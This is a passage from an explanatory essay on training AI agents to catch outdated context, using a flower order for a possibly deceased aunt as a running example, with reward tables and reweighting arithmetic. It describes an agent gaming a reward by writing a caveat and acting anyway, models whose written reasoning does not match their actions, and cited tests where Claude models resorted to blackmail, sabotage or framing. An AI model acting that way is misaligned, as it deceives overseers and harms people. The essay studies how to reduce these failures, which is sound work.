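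What an agent learns from these numbers depends on how well it can detect a change. The agent in the earlier example catches 95% of changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of unchanged cases. If 1% of orders follow a death, there is a 16% chance that Ruth has died when a warning sign appears. Ordering then loses 32.2 on average, holding back loses 8.4 and asking loses 5.8, so the agent should ask. When there is no warning sign, it should order.

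Small changes to the reward can produce a very different agent. The next table shows the most rewarding behaviour under each setting.

| Setting | With no sign of a death | After a sign |
|---|---|---|
| The reward above | Orders | Asks |
| A needless question costs nothing | Asks | Asks |
| A question costs 10 instead of 1 | Orders | Holds back |
| Sending flowers after a death costs 20 instead of 200 | Orders | Orders |
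| The reward above, but half the training cases involve a death | Asks | Holds back |

If training puts no penalty on questions, the agent asks every year. If the penalty is too high, the agent never asks, and about five in six of the orders it drops without asking are for an aunt who is still alive. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent asks only after a sign when the penalty is between about 0.09 and 3.6, so the developer doesn't need to set it precisely within that range.

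The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make, because matched pairs are the best way to test an agent and a developer might reuse them for training. Half of the cases in such a set involve a change, so even when the agent sees no sign of one, the chance that Ruth has died is 5%, which is high enough to make asking worthwhile. An agent trained on this set always asks before ordering flowers, even though every penalty is correct.

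The developer can keep the pairs and reweight the rewards. If deaths precede 1% of real orders but 50% of training cases, the software should multiply the rewards in those cases by 0.01/0.50, or 0.02, and the rewards in the other cases by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. The penalty is then 4 for a miss, 1.98 for a needless question and 19.8 for a missed birthday. The penalty for a miss is so small because deaths are fifty times as common in the training set as in real life.

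### Why a mention should earn nothing

If training gives the agent a bonus whenever it mentions that something may have changed, the agent could collect the bonus by writing "Ruth's circumstances may have changed" before every order and then sending the flowers anyway.

Models don't always act on what they write. In Su and colleagues' tests, models often noted that an appointment had passed and then ignored that fact. Cheng and colleagues found that in 25% of cases, the small Qwen3-1.7B reasoned that it should answer directly but called a tool anyway. This mismatch caused 61% of its unnecessary calls. The mismatch rate was below 2% in the three largest Qwen3 models they tested, so the problem may matter less in larger models.

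An omission from a model's written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence that the model missed something. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The reward should therefore depend on what the agent does, though the written reasoning is still useful for finding out why an attempt failed.

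### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A model that has practised on thousands of flower orders may learn only about flowers, so it might do better to learn why an outdated order can hurt someone. The best evidence for this approach comes from a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

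The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always behaved well. The model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained the values behind its choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

They then tried examples in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice. These were much less like the test, since the assistant only had to give advice. Yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%.

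In separate automated audits, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Similar training for stale context might include an example in which a user asks how a charity should handle yearly cards to elderly donors. A good reply would explain who could be hurt by a card, what the charity should check, and when it should wait. The developer would then test the model on orders like Maya's that were not in its training data.

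This may work less well here than in the blackmail tests, where the model was shown the dilemma and had to choose properly. Maya's assistant may never connect the funeral email with the flowers, however much it cares about her feelings. Training on reasons could make it more willing to look for such a connection, but it may still need practice at finding one.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one method that generalised and one that didn't. Neither source tested stale context, so a developer shouldn't assume that either result applies to it without trying both kinds of training and testing them on unfamiliar cases.

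Later training could also undo the gains. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that further training also targeted harmful behaviour. An assistant later trained mainly to finish more tasks might become less willing to hold back.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers. But the same question remains open. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

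Such agents could search for ways to reduce outdated actions too, once somebody has built a benchmark that measures misses and false alarms.

### Training compared with other fixes

| Approach | Main cost | What it can cover | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Examples, computing and retesting, again for each new model | Situations nobody listed, if the training generalises | The order looks normal and no record explains it |
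| Revising the memory | Extra model calls as messages arrive | Facts in the user's notes | A wrong label, which the user can find and reverse |
| Checks in ordinary software | A developer's time for each service | Listed conditions that have a readable source | A blocked order with a stated reason, or a normal-looking order if the condition wasn't on the list |

Training a small model can be inexpensive. Cheng and colleagues paid about $1,800 for human judgements on all of TicToc and trained each model on four graphics processors. The judgements cost the same as about 16,000 StateAuditor checks, at about $0.11 per reply. Once trained, a model adds little to the cost of each order, whereas a memory system like CUPMem has to keep revising its notes as long as Maya keeps writing.

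Where software can read the current value, having it do so is a better first step than training the agent. Showing Opus 5 the clinic's current location fixed nearly all of its bookings without any training. A check on whether the shared account is open would also keep working if the developer switched models.

No such check can tell whether "Ruth loved that garden" means that she has died, and training could help most with messages like this. But mistakes that come from training are also the hardest to trace, because a developer can correct a faulty rule or note directly but can't look up which parameters led the assistant to ignore the cousin's message. Training can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. An assistant that has learned to be careful about birthdays may start holding back the heating bill, so after each round the developer needs to rerun the tasks that should not have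 changed as well as the flowers order.
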